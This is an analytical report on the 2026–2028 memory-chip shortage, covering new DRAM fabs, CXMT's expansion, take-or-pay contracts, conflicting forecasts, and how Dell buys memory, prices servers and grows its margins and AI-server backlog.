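Samsung and Micron are also making smaller additions. Samsung is filling the remaining halls of P4, an existing building in Pyeongtaek. Micron is adding clean-room space in Hiroshima, Japan, and has begun a second clean room at Tongluo, about the same size as the fab it bought there. Its new plant in Singapore, due to contribute from the first half of 2027, will package DRAM dies into HBM stacks but will not make more dies.

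Six of the seven plants in the table should produce their first chips before 2029, which is inconsistent with Michael Dell's warning if he meant that no important fab would open before then. The table supports him if he meant that the new fabs would not reach full output until 2029 or 2030. In that case, HardverFokusz's version of the interview, which refers to full capacity, is the more accurate one. Micron's description, that industry supply will improve "gradually in 2028", is between these two readings.

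Companies can also change these dates. Micron brought ID1 forward from the second half of 2027 to mid-2027, and SK hynix moved the opening of its first Yongin clean room from May 2027 to February. Companies may delay projects too. Micron repeated in June that it would adjust its supply plans to the market, and the events of 2023 show how quickly a memory maker will do so.

The three plants that start in 2027 and the two more that start in 2028 are not expected to close the gap, apparently because they will only keep supply growth from slowing. Micron expects the industry's bit shipments to rise by a low-20s percentage in 2028, the same as in 2027 and, if anything, slightly less than in 2026.

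For decades, manufacturers increased memory output mostly by shrinking the memory cells to fit more on each wafer. Micron's next process, 1-delta, should still store about 25% more bits in the same area when it reaches volume production in the second half of 2027. But Micron says that each new process now adds bits more slowly, and that the growing need for wafers requires more clean-room space. Manufacturers have already been taking some of that space from NAND flash, which limits the supply of storage chips.

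HBM takes a share of what remains. Suppose that 20% of DRAM wafers went to HBM in 2026, as in the example above, making up almost 8% of the bits, and that total shipments grow 22% a year and HBM shipments 50%. The supply of conventional DRAM would then grow about 19% a year, slightly slower than the total, and in 2028 would be about 42% higher than in 2026. PC makers could manage with that growth if they were the only customers.

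Other buyers are also competing with data centres for conventional DRAM. Micron expects data centres to receive more than twice as many bits of DRAM and NAND in 2026 as in 2024. Total DRAM shipments will have grown by roughly half over those two years. If data centres took half of all DRAM bits in 2024 and that amount doubled by 2026, as forecast, everyone else would get no more than in 2024. The fabs opening in 2027 and 2028 could close the gap between supply and demand only if data-centre demand grew much more slowly than it has.

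### Could CXMT fill the gap?

The largest addition to supply before 2029 may come from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's main DRAM maker, rather than from the three big manufacturers. TechRadar's *Analysts forecast Chinese RAM surge through 2028* reports forecasts by Counterpoint Research and TrendForce that CXMT will expand from about 320,000 wafers in 2026 to 420,000, and could double its production by 2028, which would mean about 640,000. These figures are presumably per month, the industry's usual measure.

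CXMT's wafers each hold fewer bits than Samsung's or Micron's. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so CXMT has to print fine patterns with older equipment, which takes more steps and makes the smallest cells harder to produce. It can make DDR5 for PCs and servers and low-power DRAM for phones, but at the start of 2026 it was still working towards volume production of HBM3, two generations before the HBM4 in NVIDIA's newest systems. CXMT can therefore do little to ease a shortage of accelerators, at least outside China.

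TechRadar expects the additional chips to go mostly to the Chinese market. Chinese phone, PC and server makers are short of memory too, and the government wants them to rely less on foreign suppliers. American law also discourages companies such as Dell from buying them. From December 2027, a provision passed in 2022 will prohibit US federal agencies from buying electronics that contain CXMT's chips. A PC maker with government customers would then need separate product lines to use them.

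But chips that stay in China can still help buyers elsewhere. If a Chinese phone maker buys its DRAM from CXMT instead of Samsung or SK hynix, those two companies can sell the chips to someone else. Conventional DRAM follows common standards, so this substitution is fairly easy. The effect would be smaller if Chinese companies used the new supply to make more devices and servers rather than to replace imports. Of all the expansions due by 2028, CXMT's is the most likely to ease the shortage for PCs earlier than Michael Dell expects, even if his company buys no chips from CXMT.

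### How much of the output already has a buyer

A new fab helps only customers who can still buy its chips. The market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity, Android Authority reported on 3 December 2026 in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*.

Micron had committed a higher share, more than 75% of its 2027 output, by the end of September, and most of its talks with customers were about 2028, according to Swain. Micron's figure covers one company and a later period, so the two percentages do not conflict.

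Much of this is in long-term "take-or-pay" agreements, under which the customer pays for the agreed volume whether or not it wants the chips. In June Micron had 16 such agreements, covering about 20% of its DRAM and a third of its NAND. Seven were with large or medium-sized customers and typically ran to the end of 2030. The other nine were with smaller customers in the car industry, where agreements generally last three years. The largest agreements generally set a maximum price at the market level of the second quarter of 2026, and a minimum that would still give Micron better margins than the best quarter of any earlier boom. By September Micron had signed 26 agreements, some running to 2031, with at least $150 billion of committed revenue and $32 billion of financial commitments from customers, mostly cash deposits.

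These contracts affect which buyers go short, but not the total number of chips. Suppose buyers want 110 units and manufacturers can make only 100. If everyone shared the shortage equally, each buyer would be 9% short. If customers with contracts take the 50 units they need, the rest want 60 and get 50, so they are 17% short. If 75 units are under contract, the rest want 35 and get 25, so they are 29% short. A modest overall shortage therefore becomes severe for a company without a contract, and Dell's position depends on what it has signed.

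The agreements also make new fabs more likely. In 2023 the manufacturers stopped building because they could not be sure of selling the output, and Micron's chief financial officer, Mark Murphy, now cites the contracts as a reason for spending so much on buildings. But if AI demand falls, cloud companies that have to pay for memory they no longer need will try to resell it, unless their contracts forbid that. Those sales could lower spot prices long before the New York fab produces its first wafer.

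## Who else expects a shortage to 2030, and the reasons for doubt

Michael Dell's forecast for 2027 has wide support, even among analysts who expect prices to fall soon afterwards. Forecasters disagree about 2028 and later.

SK hynix's forecast extends furthest among the memory makers. In the July interview in which he called 2027 the worst year, its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said he expected demand to exceed the company's production capacity until after 2030 (杨, *SK海力士CEO：2027年将迎来史上最严重存储芯片短缺，供不应求或持续至2030年后*). That forecast covered only SK hynix's own customers and fabs, but in October the company warned that the shortage across the whole market could persist through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

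Other forecasts from the industry do not extend to 2030. Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK hynix's parent group, expected demand to far exceed supply through 2027 (Moon, 2026, *South Korea’s SK chief warns AI memory shortage could turn geopolitical*). Samsung expects the shortage to last through 2028 (권, 2026, *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*). Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in late September that conditions would be "much tighter in calendar 2027 and 2028 than they were in 2026", Swain reported. Mehrotra compared both years with 2026, so his forecast allows for the market to ease between 2027 and 2028. He said Micron could not see a date for a return to balance.

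The longest forecast comes from Chen Li-bai, chairman of Adata, a Taiwanese company that buys memory chips and sells them as modules and drives. In July he said the shortage could last another decade, and he did not expect an AI bubble to burst before 2030, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Adata boss predicts memory shortages and soaring DRAM prices will persist*. Ten years is long enough to plan and build two generations of fabs, so his forecast assumes that demand will outgrow even that new capacity.

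### The case for earlier relief

The Taiwanese research firm TrendForce makes the most detailed case. On 30 July it still expected tight supply and rising prices throughout 2027. It lowered that forecast on 25 and 27 November, according to *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026), a report by the Japanese phone site すまほん!!. TrendForce now expects DRAM to stay short through 2027, but with contract prices rising more slowly each quarter and perhaps no longer rising in the second half. In its central scenario, prices for all types of conventional DRAM start falling in the first quarter of 2028.

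TrendForce bases that date on two expectations. It expects the supply of bits to grow strongly from 2026 to 2028, because manufacturers are adding capacity and moving to denser processes, and it expects growth in server shipments to slow in 2028. In its pessimistic scenario, the slowdown comes a year earlier, server makers cut purchases and run down stocks, and prices start falling in the fourth quarter of 2027.

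TrendForce lists several reasons why companies have become more cautious since October. The results of the US midterm elections may slow data-centre construction. NVIDIA may change how it helps finance "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power. New US export rules restrict advanced chips for data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies.

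Other analysts also expect the pressure to ease. Counterpoint Research expects prices to stabilize around mid-2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Goldman Sachs expects a strong 2027 but is cautious about 2028, and it sharply cut its target prices for Samsung and SK hynix shares. In the same analysis, it found that 2027 might be the tightest year for DRAM supply in fifteen years, according to a headline linked from 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). In its June PC outlook, IDC expected the shortage to continue through 2027.

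TrendForce's record is a reason for caution. In July 2025, its *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) said contract prices had become more likely to fall in the first half of 2026, but they nearly doubled in the first quarter alone. The firm had expected tariffs and cautious companies to weaken demand, and it now expects political uncertainty and cautious companies to do the same.

### Short supply, rising prices and high prices

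Morales (2026), in *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*, compared TrendForce's outlook with the manufacturers' forecasts. The two conflict less than the headline suggests, because the manufacturers mostly forecast how long supply will be short, while the analysts mostly forecast prices.

| Forecaster | Supply | Contract prices |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | Short through 2030 | No forecast |
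| Samsung | Short through 2028 | No forecast |
| Micron | 2027 and 2028 much tighter than 2026 | No forecast |
| Adata | Short for another decade | Continue to soar |
| Counterpoint | No end date | Stable from about mid-2027 |
| TrendForce, central scenario | Short through 2027, easing in 2028 | Flat in late 2027, falling from early 2028 |

In a shortage, prices keep rising only if buyers can pay more, and they can stay high for years after they stop rising. In October, Han (2026) reported in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that price growth had slowed sharply while the shortage was getting worse. Industry sources expected supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. Total output is growing, so the decline is probably in the supply left for buyers without long-term agreements.

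Prices can fall even in a tight market. In March 2026, a 32 GB DDR5 module that had cost nearly 3,000 yuan in China fell by between 500 and 1,050 yuan within about a week, and the most desperate sellers accepted 1,950, TrendForce reported. An executive at a module company attributed the fall to weaker demand from people building PCs and to traders clearing their stocks. These sales gave server makers no more chips, because the traders were selling existing modules while large buyers were competing for chips that manufacturers had yet to make. Contract prices rose by about 60% in the following quarter.

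### How earlier shortages ended

Memory has a long history of shortages that turned into gluts. The average contract price PC makers paid for a standard 8-gigabit DDR4 chip fell 64%, from $8.19 in September 2018 to $2.94 by July 2019. It recovered to $4.10 in the summer of 2021, then fell 68% to $1.30 by September 2023. Both times, customers had stockpiled chips during the boom and bought less while they used them up.

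DRAM prices then changed direction more quickly. Asia Business Daily's *In Q4 Last Year, Decline Compared to Q1 Increase* reported that TrendForce expected them to rise 13% to 18% in the last quarter of 2023, after manufacturers cut production and the excess stock ran down. Little more than a year later, TrendForce forecast a fall of 8% to 13% in conventional DRAM prices for the first quarter of 2025, according to I-Connect007's *Passive Buyer Strategies Drive DRAM Contract Prices Down Across the Board*. The AI boom was already under way by then but did not prevent the fall.

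TechInsights' *The Ceiling Became the Floor* (2026) argues that this upturn differs from earlier ones because HBM is shrinking the supply of conventional DRAM and large buyers are committing to volumes years ahead instead of waiting for prices to correct. In the first quarter of 2026, prices passed the level the firm's analysts had modelled as an absolute ceiling.

HBM would also make a glut worse if AI spending fell. If demand for AI servers collapsed, a manufacturer with 20% of its wafers on HBM could move them all back to conventional DRAM and make a quarter more of it without a new fab.

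NAND flash shows how quickly the outlook can change. TrendForce forecast that contract prices would rise by up to 75% in the second quarter of 2026. It expected a clear shortage that year and no meaningful new capacity before late 2027 or 2028, as quoted in TweakTown's *DRAM prices to increase by up to 63% in Q2*. By late November it was forecasting a glut in 2027, with contract prices falling by up to 5% in the first quarter and prices for all product types falling from the second.

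Chinese cloud companies had cut their 2027 orders for solid-state drives because they could not get enough GPUs and already held large stocks. Manufacturers were raising NAND output by 25% to 30%, partly by stacking more layers of cells on each chip and storing more bits per cell, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*.

DRAM makers can't increase output that way, so the same reversal would probably take longer. Some Chinese cloud companies also reduced their planned purchases of server DRAM, but North American ones immediately bought the freed supply. GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) attributes DRAM's different timetable to who buys the memory that cloud operators release. The DRAM shortage therefore depends heavily on a few American companies.

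### Are the orders real?

Double orders for servers also inflate orders for memory. If a customer needs 100 servers and orders 100 from each of two companies, both companies order memory for 100 servers, and the memory makers see twice the real demand. If many customers then cancel their extra orders, a shortage can end in weeks.

Michael Dell says his company sees no double ordering. CRN reports that he told investors Dell works more directly with customers than its competitors do. That contact is less useful for judging whether the largest cloud companies are double ordering, since they buy memory directly from memory makers.

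Early ordering is harder to rule out, and one of Dell's partners has seen it. C.R. Howdyshell, who runs the reseller Advizex, said planning around the shortage was "creating some pull-forward spend from customers" and would also affect next year's spending. Such orders are genuine, but buying a server in 2026 instead of 2027 makes current demand look stronger and reduces later demand.

Long-term contracts are better evidence against over-ordering than anyone's assurances, because take-or-pay terms discourage customers from ordering extra. SK hynix has such agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. The company says its DRAM and HBM output is effectively sold out until 2029, but that includes deals still under negotiation, which customers can abandon. The Chinese cloud companies' cuts also suggest that contracted orders are firmer, since the server DRAM they gave up was outside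 their long-term agreements.

However, a customer with a contract can still misjudge its needs. If a cloud company agreed to buy memory for data centres it never built, that memory would be surplus.

### Can the cloud companies keep paying?

In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that the largest cloud companies' capital spending would rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. It expected memory's share of that spending to grow from 47% to 68%. For every $100 the companies spend in 2026, $47 would go to memory and $53 to everything else. In 2027 they would spend $150, with $102 for memory and $48 for everything else. Memory would take more than the entire increase, leaving less for buildings, processors and power equipment than the year before.

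They might accept that for a year, but they seem unlikely to do so until 2030. Google's free cash flow, the money left after its investments, was already negative $9.1 billion in its latest quarter, and Amazon's was negative $42.4 billion over twelve months, according to Scott (2026), in *Dell's (NYSE*. Both companies can borrow, but lenders will eventually want returns. South Korea's central bank estimated in October that the country's exports could be as much as $100 billion lower than forecast if large American technology companies cut their infrastructure spending.

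Samsung's Kim Yong-kwan, who heads strategy for its chip division, responded to part of this concern in November. He said neoclouds make up only about 8% of the market, so financial trouble at some of them was unlikely to threaten AI's overall growth. His argument does not cover a cutback by one of the largest cloud companies.

### Who profits from a forecast of scarcity

Customers who expect a long shortage sign longer contracts and accept higher prices, so memory makers gain when others believe their forecasts. In the third quarter of 2026 SK hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion, a margin of 80%. Kwak gave his July interview just after the company raised $26.5 billion from investors in the United States. Adata gains too, since its chip inventory becomes more valuable when prices rise. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* forecast that Samsung,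 SK hynix and Micron would earn about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028.

These companies also know their order books and construction schedules better than anyone else, so their interest is a reason to examine their actions as well as their statements. SK hynix plans to invest at least 40 trillion won in capacity in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025 but less than half of its operating profit in the third quarter alone. A lack of clean rooms partly explains that restraint. According to 杨, SK hynix has also signed more long-term contracts to protect itself against a possible glut, which is sensible but somewhat at odds with a forecast of shortage beyond 2030.

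Shareholders are less convinced than customers that the shortage will last. By late October SK hynix's shares had fallen just over 50% from their mid-year peak, despite record profits, because investors worried that AI spending would slow. TrendForce and Counterpoint sell research, so they don't have the stake in high prices that memory makers do, but TrendForce's 2025 forecast was still poor.

### Intel's warning

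On 29 October Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told investors that customers had begun "signaling a PC slowdown based on the memory prices and availability". PC makers were reducing their stocks of Intel's processors to match weaker sales. Intel did not expect conditions to improve until memory prices and supply began to return to normal.

The next day Dell's shares fell 11%, HP's fell 9%, and those of the server makers Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Super Micro fell 7% each. Intel's warning cannot explain the whole fall, because Super Micro sells no consumer PCs. Scott also cites concern about the cloud companies' spending.

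If memory becomes so expensive that a customer keeps an old PC, Intel loses a sale even though it has plenty of processors, and the memory makers lose that demand too. High prices thus reduce the shortage by driving some buyers away, and the market can return to balance while many people still have less memory than they wanted.

Cloud providers and server makers are economizing too. Since the first half of 2026, they have switched some machines from 96 or 128 GB memory modules to 32 or 64 GB ones, according to TrendForce research that Swain cites. Some of that demand may not return if software runs acceptably with less memory. Otherwise, customers will add memory as soon as they can afford it, and the shortage will last longer.

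### What contract prices indicate about 2027

The table shows TrendForce's forecasts for conventional DRAM. The 2026 figures come from TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026), TweakTown, DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) and Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). The 2027 figures come from EconoTimes's report of a TrendForce presentation in Seoul on 18 November, a week before TrendForce lowered its outlook. The last column starts with a price of 100 in the last quarter of 2025 and applies the middle of each range, using 60% for the second quarter of 2026.

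| Quarter | Change from previous quarter | Price level |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | +90–95% | 193 |
| Q2 2026 | up to +63% | 308 |
| Q3 2026 | +13–18% | 356 |
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% | 400 |
| Q1 2027 | +5–10% | 430 |
| Q2 2027 | +3–8% | 454 |
| Q3 2027 | 0–5% | 465 |
| Q4 2027 | 0–5% | 477 |

Micron's results support the third-quarter figure, since its DRAM prices rose by a high-teens percentage in the quarter it reported in September. Spot prices have begun to slip. On 27 November a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $60.33, down 0.71% from the previous trading day, and an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip cost $42.71, down 0.95%. The DDR4 price is still more than five times the contract price at the 2018 peak, although spot prices can be well above what large buyers pay.

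On TrendForce's figures, prices would end 2027 at nearly five times their late-2025 level. If they then fell 10% in every quarter of 2028, about the rate TrendForce forecast for early 2025, they would still end that year at three times the late-2025 level. TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028* mentions an analyst who suggested that prices could return to "pre-AI pricing". Even a return to the late-2025 level would require a fall of almost 80%, more than in either of the earlier slumps.

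Although price increases are slowing, the average price in 2027 would still be about 45% higher than in 2026. Most of the 2026 rise came early in the year, but buyers will pay the higher level throughout 2027. TrendForce expects DRAM revenue, including HBM, to rise 69% to $1.15 trillion in 2027, which gives a similar result: if shipments grow by about 22%, revenue per bit rises by almost 40%. Even if contract prices stopped rising in the middle of 2027 and fell 20% in the last quarter, the year's average would still be about 35% above that of 2026.

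## How Dell buys memory and passes on its cost

According to TrendForce's mid-November figures, large buyers will pay on average about 45% more for conventional DRAM in 2027 than in 2026. Dell can try to pay less than the market price, but it will have to either pass most of such a large increase on to its customers, as it has done so far, or accept lower profits.

### Buying late and committing early

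Dell buys DRAM shortly before it assembles a machine, and it signs long-term supply agreements with memory makers. IT之家 reported both methods in October and added that Dell had not said to what extent they covered consumer products. 金融界 gave the same details in almost the same words, so the two reports probably share a source.

When Dell buys memory late, it holds less stock that could lose value, and it knows which modules it needs because the customer has usually chosen a configuration. But by then Dell has usually quoted a price too, so any rise in memory prices between the quote and the purchase reduces its profit. It also risks finding no chips for sale.

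Buying late is expensive when prices rise quickly. By TrendForce's figures, memory contract prices roughly tripled between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Bloomberg reported that Lenovo had started stockpiling by November 2025. Any of those chips it still had in the spring would have cost it about a third of the new price. If prices fall in 2028, as TrendForce expects, companies with less stock will have the advantage.

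A long-term agreement makes Dell more likely to get its chips, but the effect on cost depends on the terms. If the agreed price follows the market, Dell has no protection against increases. A maximum price would protect it. In a glut, however, a minimum price like Micron's could leave Dell paying more than its competitors, and take-or-pay terms could leave it with chips it didn't need. The October reports don't include volumes or prices for Dell's agreements.

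The methods work well together because an agreement can reserve a year's supply while Dell takes delivery in small lots. Dell would then be much less exposed to missing parts and would mainly face higher prices, which it can pass on. This fits what Jeff Clarke said on the November 2025 earnings call: "First rule of our supply chain is to get the parts" (Dell Technologies, 2025).

Memory makers could sell the same chips to cloud companies, so Dell has to give them a reason to commit. Michael Dell said in September that they see his company as a "reliable counterparty" that will take their output through every market cycle. CRN reported him as saying that, before building a fab, they look for customers who will still be buying in 2032 and 2038. In April, he said the 2023 slump had left memory makers "like scared little puppies", according to IT Channel Oxygen's *Memory crisis ‘like the Superbowl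 for us’, Michael Dell says* (2026).

The argument is reasonable, because a company that sells PCs, storage and ordinary servers would still need memory if AI spending collapsed, and a neocloud might not. It is less persuasive against the largest cloud companies, which are also likely to be buying memory in 2038 and have much bigger budgets.

### What is in the $29.4 billion of stock?

Dell's inventories rose from $10.4 billion to $29.4 billion in a year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Dell Technologies Q3 2027* (2026), although a company that buys late should have small inventories. As recently as November 2025, David Kennedy, Dell's chief financial officer, said that inventory had been roughly flat over the year and that the pattern of purchase commitments had not noticeably changed.

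Sales doubled over the same twelve months, so Dell would have needed about $21 billion of inventory to cover the same number of days. The other $8 billion or so raised that cover from about 44 days of sales, measured at cost, to about 62.

The inventory total doesn't separate memory chips from accelerators, half-built racks or finished machines. Higher prices explain some of it, since DRAM contract prices roughly quadrupled between late 2025 and late 2026. AI servers probably explain more. Dell sold $22.0 billion of them in the quarter, or about $1.7 billion a week, and Clarke said the company tests each complete rack before shipping it (Dell Technologies, 2026). Each extra week that racks spend in the factory therefore adds well over $1 billion to inventory.

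Rack shipments can be delayed for reasons unrelated to memory. Clarke said in 2025 that shipment timing depended on whether customers had buildings, power and liquid cooling ready. *AI supply chain strain means Dell wants buyers planning earlier* (Faye, 2026) reported that by September 2026 he was telling investors that shortages had spread to cooling, networking and power components. If a rack lacks one cooling part, its accelerators and memory stay in Dell's inventory until the part arrives.

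Dell may also have built up a reserve of memory, in which case the October reports described only part of its buying. The larger the reserve, the more Dell could lose if memory prices fell. If a quarter of its inventory were memory and that memory lost 20% of its value before Dell sold the machines, the loss would be about $1.5 billion, a fifth of the company's operating income for the quarter.

### From the chip price to the customer's bill

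Clarke said in November 2025 that Dell normally recovers about two-thirds of an increase in component costs within 90 days. He expected Dell to do better this time, partly because parts would be scarce as well as expensive.

By May 2026 Dell was changing prices so often that Clarke told investors, "We're repricing, it feels like, every day," Supply Chain Dive reported. He was sure customers felt the pain. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which competes with Dell in servers, was also raising prices, so customers could not easily avoid the increases by switching suppliers.

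Dell also controls how long a quote is valid. Suppose a server contains $2,000 of memory and the price of memory rises steadily by 60% in a quarter, about as fast as contract prices rose in the second quarter of 2026. If the customer accepts a quote after 30 days, the memory costs Dell about $335 more than when it made the quote. After seven days the difference is about $75. A shorter validity period moves most of that risk to the customer, who may have to ask its finance department for more money. Dell can't shift the risk this way where it has already agreed a price, and Clarke said it would honour existing contracts.

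Another way to limit the price increase is to sell a machine with less memory. Clarke said this was common in the PC industry when parts ran short, mostly in cheaper models. The price then rises less, but the customer gets a worse computer for the money. Because Dell sells directly to many of its customers, it can also steer them towards configurations it has parts for.

Michael Dell described the reverse, moving supply to where the demand is. According to 李, Clarke told Morgan Stanley in September that companies give scarce parts first to the products with the highest margins. When memory is scarce, the useful measure is profit per gigabyte. In an invented example, a laptop with $50 of profit and 16 GB of memory earns about $3 per gigabyte, while a server with $4,000 of profit and 800 GB earns $5, so Dell would build the server. It would have to plan the switch with its suppliers, because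 laptop memory doesn't fit a server.

Customers have lost some of their bargaining power. Corporate buyers used to wait for the end of a quarter, when salespeople offered discounts to meet their targets. Buyers who wait now risk having their projects queue for hardware, according to Faye's report of an interview with David Schmoock, Dell's senior vice president of global revenue operations. Dell wants customers to share their plans much earlier, and those who do can avoid delays of up to 120 days. Early plans also help Dell decide how much memory to reserve.

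In September, Michael Dell said, "Yes, costs are going up. Yes, we price all that through." He compared customers' reactions to the stages of grief. They dislike the higher price at first, then realize that going without equipment would be worse because they couldn't run their businesses, and finally ask whether Dell can supply them for the next year or two. This is a seller's account, and it describes a bank that needs servers better than a family that can keep its old laptop. In April, he had acknowledged that high prices were reducing demand for low-end PCs.

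### A worked example

In an illustrative example, a server sells for $10,000 and costs $8,000 to make, including $2,000 of memory. Its 20% gross margin is close to Dell's company-wide average. The cost of the memory then doubles to $4,000, and everything else stays the same.

| What the seller does | Revenue | Cost | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | $10,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 | 20% |
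| Keeps the old price | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 | 0% |
| Recovers two-thirds of the extra cost | $11,333 | $10,000 | $1,333 | 11.8% |
| Passes on only the extra dollars | $12,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 | 16.7% |
| Keeps the same percentage margin | $12,500 | $10,000 | $2,500 | 20% |
| Raises the margin to 25% | $13,333 | $10,000 | $3,333 | 25% |

If the seller raises the price only by the added memory cost, revenue rises 20% and profit doesn't change, so the margin falls. To keep its margin at 20%, the seller has to charge another $500, which is profit on the more expensive memory. Revenue and profit then both rise 25%, although the customer receives the same server.

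The second policy looks even better after operating expenses. Suppose salaries, research and other operating expenses come to $1,200 per server. Before the increase, the company's operating profit is $800, or 8% of revenue. If it passes on only the extra dollars, operating profit stays at $800 and the operating margin falls to 6.7%. If it keeps its gross margin at 20%, operating profit rises to $1,300 and the operating margin to 10.4%, without any improvement in efficiency.

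The two policies also differ when memory becomes cheap again and the seller's price returns to $10,000. A seller that passed on only the dollar increase in its costs loses a sixth of its revenue but none of its profit, while one that kept its percentage margin loses a fifth of both.

### How much of Dell's growth came from memory

Barclays raised this question on 14 October, when it lowered its ratings of Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the storage company NetApp. *Dell Falls 8% as Barclays Cuts Rating and Target to $574* (Moadel, 2026) reported the downgrade that morning. According to a Chinese report, *AI硬件神话遇冷？* (智通财经, 2026), Barclays had not yet seen AI meaningfully change corporate spending. The bank thought the companies' sales to businesses were strong mainly because they had passed on memory costs, and warned that revenue could suffer when memory prices fell.

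The analysts said companies typically spend only 5% of their IT budgets on AI, and that about a quarter of corporate AI spending goes to hardware. If both figures apply to the same customers, AI hardware takes just over 1% of their IT budgets, too little to cause a boom in server sales.

金融界 reported a broader claim, that a considerable part of the growth Dell had forecast for all of fiscal 2027 came from memory prices rather than real demand. The narrower claim is more credible, partly because 金融界 labels its article as AI-generated. Dell's revenue rose by $27.9 billion between the third quarters of fiscal 2026 and 2027, with about $16.4 billion of that from AI servers. Barclays' argument about ordinary corporate spending applies mainly to the remaining two-fifths. AI servers contain expensive memory too, but Dell also sold far more computing power in them.

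Most of the remaining growth came from traditional servers and networking, where revenue rose 235%. The example gives a rough idea of how much of that increase could be due to memory prices. If the $2,000 of memory quadrupled in cost, as contract prices roughly did, the server's price would rise 60% if only the extra dollars were passed on, or 75% at a constant percentage margin. Even if memory had originally been half the server's cost, the price would rise only 150% at a constant margin.

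Memory prices alone therefore don't explain the growth. Sales of more machines don't explain it either, since shipments of traditional servers were still falling in September. Each new server contains more memory than earlier ones, and processors and drives have also become more expensive. Barclays may be right that memory costs drove this revenue, but those costs depend on quantity as well as price. A customer who buys a server with four times as much memory adds to real demand, and that part of the revenue won't necessarily disappear when prices fall.

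Dell's shares fell 11% on the day of the downgrade, but this is weak evidence for Barclays' argument. 智通财经 also cited worrying revenue figures from OpenAI and fear of higher interest rates. Shares in CoreWeave, a neocloud that Barclays had not downgraded that day, fell 15%.

### Why Dell's margins widened

Dell's operating margin rose from 7.8% in the third quarter of fiscal 2026 to 13.5% in the same quarter of fiscal 2027, as calculated from the results that CBINEWS (2026) published. Sherwood News' *dell dives on double downgrade from morgan stanley* reported that a year earlier, in November 2025, Morgan Stanley had lowered its rating of Dell by two steps and cut its target price from $144 to $110 because expensive memory might hurt the company's profits.

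Most of that improvement came from operating expenses falling as a share of revenue. The share fell from 11.8% to 7%, the lowest in the company's history, on Dell's preferred measure, which excludes some costs such as share-based pay. The expenses themselves rose by about a fifth, but revenue doubled. Kennedy credited efficiency for the lower share, though higher memory prices can produce part of this effect without any gain in efficiency, as in the example.

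Dell's gross margin hardly changed. Kennedy reported 21.1% for the earlier quarter, and adding operating expenses to the two divisions' operating income gives about 21% for the later one. Passing on only the extra dollars of cost would have lowered the percentage, so Dell has done more than that. AI servers, which had earned operating margins of only around 5% in 2025, also grew from about a fifth of revenue to two-fifths, so margins on at least some products must have risen to keep the average at 21%.

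Clarke agrees that margins have risen. Morgan Stanley attributed part of the increase in server and storage margins to "margin stacking", in which a manufacturer adds extra profit on top of a higher component cost. Clarke gave two other reasons in September: companies send scarce parts to their most profitable products, and in a growing market they no longer need to cut prices to win new customers.

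Clarke's first reason explains a higher average margin better than it explains a higher margin on the same product. If Dell moves memory from a server with a 15% margin to one with a 25% margin, its average margin rises, but neither server becomes more profitable. Clarke acknowledged that margins on comparable products were widening, and his second reason is more relevant to that.

Fewer discounts would raise Dell's margin on every machine. How long that lasts depends on why Dell can discount less, which is disputed. Clarke argues that the market has permanently grown, in which case the higher margins could outlast the shortage. But if customers accept higher prices only because they can't get servers elsewhere, discounts will return once supply recovers. Schmoock's explanation supports the second view, because he linked the end of the old discount tactic to the queue for hardware.

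Clarke said in 2025 that Dell's job was to obtain the memory and "price it to the commensurate value of having that material". Such a price depends on what a scarce part is worth to the customer, which can be well above what Dell paid for it. This is close to what Morgan Stanley means by margin stacking.

Older stock may also have helped. If Dell bought the memory in the example for $2,000 but sold the server at the $12,500 price based on a $4,000 memory cost, it would make $4,500 instead of $2,500. In November 2025, a Goldman Sachs analyst asked whether Dell expected to benefit from components bought below the market price, and Clarke responded by talking about scarcity and pricing. Buying late limits this gain, but a company with two months of stock still gets some of it while prices are rising. When prices fall, the company has to sell machines containing expensive memory at prices based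 on cheaper chips.

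## What the shortage does to Dell's AI-server business

Dell's backlog of AI servers grew about sevenfold in a year, from $18.4 billion in autumn 2025 to $132.3 billion by 30 October 2026. The latest figure available when Michael Dell gave his October interview was $95 billion, from the end of July. Quarterly revenue from AI servers rose almost fourfold over the same year, so Dell was delivering far more machines, but orders grew even faster.

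### From $18.4 billion to $132.3 billion

The table follows the backlog through four quarters, in billions of dollars.

| Quarter | Backlog at start | New orders | Revenue | Backlog at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 18.4 | about 34 | about 9 | about 43 |
| Feb–Apr 2026 | about 43 | 24.3 | 16.1 | 51.3 |
| May–Jul 2026 | 51.3 | 60.9 | 16.4 | 95.0 |
| Aug–Oct 2026 | 95.0 | 60.2 | 22.0 | 132.3 |

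The spring figures come from Shrivastava (2026), in *Dell postQ*, the summer figures from Dell's *Record Results Reflect Compounding Advantages*, and the autumn figures from the results Dell Technologies published on 24 November. The approximate figures are inferred from the later quarters and Dell's published growth rates.

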